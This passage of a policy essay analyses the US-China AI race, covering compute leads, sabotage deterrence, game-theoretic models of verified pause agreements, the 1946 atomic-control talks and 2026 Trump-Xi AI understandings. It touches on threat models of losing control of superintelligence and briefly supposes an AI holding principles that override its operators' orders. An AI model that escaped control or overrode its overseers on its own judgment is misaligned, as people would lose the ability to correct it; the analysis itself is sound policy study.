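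A two-year lead gives the leader plenty of time to be careful, but it also gives the follower the strongest motive to attack, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety. If the follower is nearly level, it may go on competing peacefully, but the leader has no time to spare.

Katzke and Futerman think such a follower might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. A war game shows that players find this logic persuasive, but not that governments would act on it.

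*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The three still think a government might take the risk if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

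A follower can make the world more dangerous without attacking. If it fears for its nuclear forces, it may prepare them to launch faster or automate launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation.

The trap applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing for superintelligence. But a rival has to tell from outside which of the two the country is doing. They expect this to be easy because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, given that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and products in 2025.

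Export controls also make it harder for rivals to tell whether a country is racing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a racing country has two priorities, to avoid anything that slows its own AI development and to slow its competitors' development. If the United States withheld chips from China while slowing its own companies, it would be following only the second priority. China would feel the loss of chips immediately, but it would have to rely largely on trust that American companies were slowing down.

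### Whether each side has to race

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both sets of payoffs below are meant to change that conclusion. The numbers give the value of each outcome to one country, and were invented to illustrate an order of preference.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
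|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to both countries racing, because that makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and to one country racing alone, because that may not lead to a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their numbers, however, racing is better than holding back if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so a country that sees any chance of its rival racing would still race.

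Their case therefore depends on the further claim that if one country holds back, its rival becomes less likely to race. They also point out that sabotage or agreed penalties could make racing less attractive.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers are great enough that a country does better to hold back whenever its rival does. On their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

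Both sets of numbers are for two evenly matched countries. A country with ten times its rival's compute is more likely to win, so it gains more from racing than the follower does. The leader could therefore choose to race even when the follower would be glad to stop.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate others through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. The Allies did so to Nazi Germany's, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's.

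Such a standoff would limit what a compute lead could achieve. The leader could still run more copies of its existing models, but its rivals would attack any project that came close to a decisive advantage. The standoff would also force both sides to wait, leaving time for safety research without either government having to choose caution.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has drawn much of the criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line, because everybody knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI improves through a long series of training runs and new algorithms, and rivals may disagree about which step is intolerable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, examines the related condition that outsiders must be able to detect some level of progress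 and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, but they expect sabotage to delay AI without stopping it. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a developer no longer needed a huge data centre that others could find and attack. They also worry that if AI companies become good at resisting hackers, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which a government might fire if it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model.

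Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a capable state would probably threaten sabotage anyway if it thought a rival's AI project endangered its survival. They argue that the right measures could make this impulse more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that such a standoff may arise by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disable it.

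A large compute lead makes the second of those conditions harder to meet. China would have to disable many more data centres than the United States would, and several companies own the American ones. Moving the American effort to one secure site would protect it better from spies but, as Katzke and Futerman note, would also make it vulnerable to a single attack.

### How China sees the controls

According to Anthropic, it is mainly officials and state media in China who call the chip controls futile, while executives at leading Chinese laboratories say the shortage of compute is a main constraint and fear falling further behind. Anthropic thinks the officials want to influence American policy. It may be right, but it also wants tighter controls and chose which executives to quote. The executives also have a reason to stress the shortage if they want more chips.

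Some Chinese specialists take the American lead seriously. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Chinese military strategists believe AI could help their forces catch up with and eventually surpass America's. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese writing on nuclear strategy emphasises preserving mutual vulnerability, so an AI that removed America's vulnerability would threaten something Beijing cares about.

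None of this shows that China is racing to superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to three signs that neither country was racing: governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the parameters of many of their best models. The third sign has since weakened, because Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found in October 2026 that China did not obviously talk or act in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing almost entirely to people connected with the United States.

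Anthropic replies that statements from both capitals describe a contest, and that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors. But a government that wanted an ordinary edge, or wanted to stop depending on American chips, would likely spend this way too. So far China has responded to the controls by building, renting, smuggling and copying. If Beijing came to believe that the American lead was about to become decisive, the more violent responses would become more likely.

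### Who would hold the power

Anthropic's case for an American lead depends heavily on what an authoritarian government would do if it led instead. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of this work instead. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition and other surveillance on a scale human staff could not manage, and notes that China has sold such technology to other autocrats. It concludes that democracies need to lead because the country that builds the best systems will shape the rules for using them.

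The argument about enforcers also applies outside China, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it a similar advantage over their own country. Whoever that was, and it might be a company, the head of a project or part of the security services, would find a coup much easier. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but for an AI to do the same, it would need principles that overrode its operators' instructions. A country that built its system quickly and in secret would have little chance to debate what those principles should be.

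Courts, elections and a free press give a democracy a better chance of restraining its leader than China has. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one of the same size, but a weaker reason to want an unmatched American lead, because those institutions have never had to restrain anyone with that much power.

Safety also conflicts with the division of power. American companies can use the national lead for caution only if they slow down together, and the simplest way to do that would be to merge them into one national project. But the rivalry that makes it hard for any company to pause also stops any of them from dominating the rest. Common rules for several companies would concentrate power less than a single project would, but they would be harder to enforce.

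### A leader two years ahead without control

Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China and close to building superintelligence, but does not know how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasoning implies that the United States is not close to a decisive advantage, because that requires someone to control the AI. China might not know this, and could feel as threatened as if the system worked perfectly.

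Katzke and Futerman give numbers for a similar case, in which the United States believes that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. In their example, the United States also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and considers that as bad as losing control. A government that puts its own survival first will therefore build superintelligence.

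Their example leaves out the option of waiting, which a long lead provides. Suppose that a year of safety research would halve the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, and that China, two years behind, has a 1 per cent chance of getting there first during that year. The total risk from waiting is about 6 per cent, so the United States should wait. If China were only two months behind, its chance might be 20 per cent. The total risk from waiting would then be 24 per cent, and building at once would look like the better choice.

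These numbers are as invented as the originals, but they show how fear of an authoritarian leader can support either choice. That fear is a reason to hurry in a close race, but with a two-year lead it is only a reason not to use up the whole lead.

Waiting the extra year would be worse than building at once if it added more than about a 4 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war. China would have less reason to attack a project that had visibly stopped, but it might suspect that the work was continuing in secret. It could also steal the model, and would then have a superintelligence project that it did not know how to control either.

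The risk of abuse at home is less pressing at first, since nobody can seize power with a system that won't obey them. It becomes urgent once safety research makes the system obedient. Congress would therefore have to decide who may command the system, and who can stop them, in the same year that the laboratories are learning to control it.

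## Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement to slow down

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States slowed down alone, it would gain about a year at most, whereas an agreement with China could give both countries years and possibly decades. A compute lead would therefore do far more for safety if it helped bring about such an agreement, and it could do harm if it made one less likely.

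### Slowing alone and slowing together

In Gan's two-country model, a joint pause is safer than a pause by the leader alone, mainly because it can last longer. If both countries stop building stronger models for 12 months and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent, barely lower than the 29 per cent when only the leader pauses. But a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake it. After a joint pause of two years the chance falls to 7 per cent, and after three years to 2.3 per cent.

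These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both have finished, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A joint pause is also harder to arrange. At least two governments have to accept the same rules and auditors, and the inspections have to work against a state that wants to cheat, which can do far more to evade them than a company can. The AI Futures Project adds that unused chips would pile up during a long pause. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries could use them all for AI development, and progress might be very fast. The group suggests that American rules could come first. China might adopt similar ones for its own safety, and the experience would help both governments if they later negotiated.

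### Whether a lead makes either side willing

Anthropic claims that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in AI capability. This claim supports the tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants, but there are plausible reasons to believe it. A follower that expects to lose a race has more to gain from stopping it. A leader that is months ahead can also risk signing an agreement with imperfect inspections, because it would have time to respond if the follower cheated.

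However, the country that is behind may refuse an agreement that keeps it there. If China agreed to stop today, it would be accepting that it was seven months behind the United States with a tenth of the chips, and the United States could use that advantage as soon as the agreement ended.

The leader may also see no need for an agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". He said American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who believes this will see a pause as a loss of protection.

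### When a pause agreement holds

Gan uses a simple game to work out when two countries would both sign a pause and keep to it. Each country can pause or advance, and the payoffs are as follows:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

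The payoffs take account of the risk of catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of controlling what happens afterwards and the cost of development. The numbers are invented. What matters most is their order, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could change what each country does, and the argument runs like this:

1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If the other country does find out, it restarts its own programme, and both get the 1.0 of a race.
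2. Cheating is unattractive if its average payoff is no higher than the 2.5 from pausing. This requires at least a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time.
3. The time available is the response window. For a cheating follower, it is the catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they miss it for w months is e^(−mw). A 32 per cent chance of discovery therefore needs m = 0.383/w.
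4. Monitoring costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains when both pause instead of racing, so m cannot be higher than 1.5/27, or 0.056.
5. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, which is 6.9 months.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement works. Inspectors would need 31 months on average to discover a cheat.

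That is a low standard, because 68 per cent of secret advances would succeed at the minimum level of monitoring. The agreement survives only because governments in the game care about average outcomes. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of missing a secret advance would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for, so it would not sign with these payoffs and costs.

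### Why the window shrinks

The pause stops countries from building stronger models, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day, and its research goes four times as fast. It has the same distance to cover, so it catches up in less time.

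The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it. An outsider comparing the leader's and follower's best models would see no change, because the gap between the models would be the same as on the first day.

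The date depends heavily on the inputs. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement if it cost twice as much. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would be month 10.9. The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking. This makes pausing more valuable to both countries and moves the limit to month 25.5.

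A treaty that also capped the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking, because a late secret programme would have no more compute than an early one. The two governments would then have to agree on how many chips each could have.

### How the size of the lead changes the agreement

Gan varies the follower's research speed and the leader's expected share of control if the two countries race. In all the cases below, the follower starts six months behind.

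| Case | Window at the start | Window needed | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example: follower's research at 13% of the leader's speed, equal shares of control | 12.0 months | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| Follower's research at 27% | 9.1 months | 6.9 months | month 8.0 |
| Follower's research at 42% | 7.6 months | 6.9 months | month 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute | 4.4 months | 6.9 months | never starts |
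| Leader would win 55% of control | 12.0 months | 8.9 months | month 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% of control | 12.0 months | 11.2 months | month 2.9 |

The best argument that a compute lead helps an agreement is that a follower with more compute leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. China's chip count implies that its research runs at about 32 per cent of American speed, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. Interpolating between those rows suggests that an agreement would last roughly six months, or a little under two years at half the monitoring cost.

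A lead also makes cheating more tempting to the follower if it gives the leader a better chance of winning. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control, the follower's payoff from a joint pause falls from 2.5 to 2.1, because it expects a smaller share after the pause. A successful secret advance would still be worth 3.2 to the follower. Stopping the follower from cheating therefore takes a stronger deterrent, although the follower has less to gain from paying for one.

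These two effects can work against each other. In Gan's model, if the follower's research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed and the countries expect equal shares of control, the agreement lasts eight months. If chip controls then cut the follower's speed to 13 per cent, the agreement would last nearly 11 months if the leader's expected share rose to 55 per cent, but less than three if it rose to 60 per cent. Gan does not estimate how much a compute lead changes the shares, so the model does not show which effect would be larger.

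The follower also has to worry about the leader cheating. The main example assumes that a secret American advance would take 12 months to become decisive, however late in the pause it began. If growing compute shortens that time too, the agreement can last only until month 12.4. The game also leaves out the risk of hidden chips. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could match the rival's entire stock by secretly running a tenth of its own. China would therefore have good reason to ask for very thorough inspections of American data centres.

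### What the result assumes

In the game, the leader suffers a decisive loss if the follower overtakes it during the pause. In Gan's example, however, the leader would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full three-year pause. If what matters is reaching that level first, the follower's cheating is less dangerous and the leader is freer to sign an agreement.

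The game's cost of monitoring is probably too low, because it includes only money and other resources. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn where to attack it or how its owner builds models. In the game, every finding is also true and public, so a government never restarts because of a false alarm.

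The threat to restart has to be believable too. If a race carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, as in the main two-country scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join in. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement could last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Under the lower risk estimate of 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails within days.

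Even when every condition holds, both countries may still race if each expects the other to. A lead doesn't remove that possibility.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a much larger lead in nuclear weapons than it has in AI, and tried to negotiate while it was ahead. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. He based this partly on their shortage of uranium, since the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the high-grade ore they knew about. The scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant were closer in 1944, when they told the government that another country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

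The Soviet Union found uranium in Central Europe and Central Asia, and spies gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb. This precedent suggests that controlling one scarce input may not preserve a lead for decades.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

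Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal that reversed the order of the steps. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls later. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

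The failure fits both objections to negotiating from a large lead. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. In August 1945, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapon until it was sure that other countries could not arm themselves. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

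A smaller American lead might not have saved the plan, because the two governments distrusted each other for many other reasons. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and each side could count the other's launch sites by satellite. That history seems to show that parity helps an agreement, whereas in Gan's game a lead helps. A likely explanation is that a few dozen hidden missiles made little difference to a country that already had more than a thousand, while cheating on an AI pause could matter within months.

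The comparison also fails in other ways. In 1946 only one side had the weapon, whereas China already has models about seven months behind the American ones. The American government faced no danger from its own bombs comparable to losing control of an AI system, so it had less reason to stop for its own safety. In the agreement game, lower risk of catastrophe supplies 60 per cent of what each country gains by pausing, and Baruch could offer much less of that benefit.

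### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China began regular talks about AI in 2026, but their public statements contain no limit on how fast either country may develop it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

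According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the next meeting that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Shared methods would be useful groundwork for inspections. The same report says Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so in this case, at least, the lead was a reason to agree to less.

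Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new rule on rented chips. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Czech news report, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says the Chinese account calls on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military systems. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the same report.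 The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. At the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position is hard to reconcile with a verified pause, which would need foreign inspectors in American data centres.

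The United States was well ahead in AI throughout these talks, and its lead evidently did not prevent them. This mildly supports Anthropic's claim about engagement. But an alert channel and an unwritten understanding require the leader to give up very little, so they are weak evidence of whether the two countries could agree on something that required major concessions.

### Chips as a bargaining chip

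Chips caused much of the friction around the Shenzhen meeting, but neither government appears to have traded them for anything on AI safety. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

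The two governments bargain over chips in their trade dispute. HeadTopics reports that Trump put off tougher limits and told journalists he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested on Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced.

China also has leverage in this dispute because it can restrict exports of critical minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Anyone seeking a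 safety agreement in exchange for chips would have to compete with officials who want minerals and farm purchases instead.

The chips that Washington is willing to sell may not be worth much to Beijing. Bessent remarked on the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200. Better chips would be more attractive, but they would undermine the agreement they were meant to secure. In Gan's table, a follower whose research speed rises from 27 to 42 per cent of the leader's can support a pause of two and a half months instead of eight. On the model's assumptions, the follower's compute would have to grow from about 7 to 18 per cent of the leader's to produce that rise.

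Renting China some computing power would avoid part of this problem. If the chips were in data centres that inspectors could visit, China could use them to serve customers but not for secret training, and the United States could cut off access if it found cheating elsewhere. Washington's November rule restricts this kind of access, so the United States could offer to relax it for inspected data centres, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

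### The verified pause in "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow down together. They agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, they pause frontier development, and they restart it in 2040. Gan summarises how they check on each other during the pause:

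- Each country declares its compute.
- Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres.
- Training takes place only in audited clusters.
- Both countries make their AI research transparent.

The scenario relies on engineers altering data centres so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones, which lets companies keep serving customers. Without that preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips. Governments would also need to look for "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement, and the AI Futures Project wants them to start limiting it now.

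The plan would make all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to spot and discourage work on capabilities. It would also remove much of the leader's advantage in algorithms, making its compute lead more important to its security. To deal with the chips that pile up during the pause, the scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could use its stock to race if the agreement collapsed.

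A five-year pause is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example. If compute doubled every six months, each country would end the pause with about a thousand times its starting compute. On the example's figures, the follower's catch-up time would then be about five weeks. This is a rough estimate, because the example starts its pause with weaker models than Plan A does, and compute might grow more slowly when nobody could train with it. But unless inspectors could discover cheating within weeks, a pause this long would probably also need a limit on new chips.

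Under that limit, the two governments would have to negotiate the compute ratio. The United States would presumably want to keep something like ten to one, and China would want to narrow it. Countries that were behind have sometimes accepted an unequal ratio. In 1922 Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, partly because both countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.
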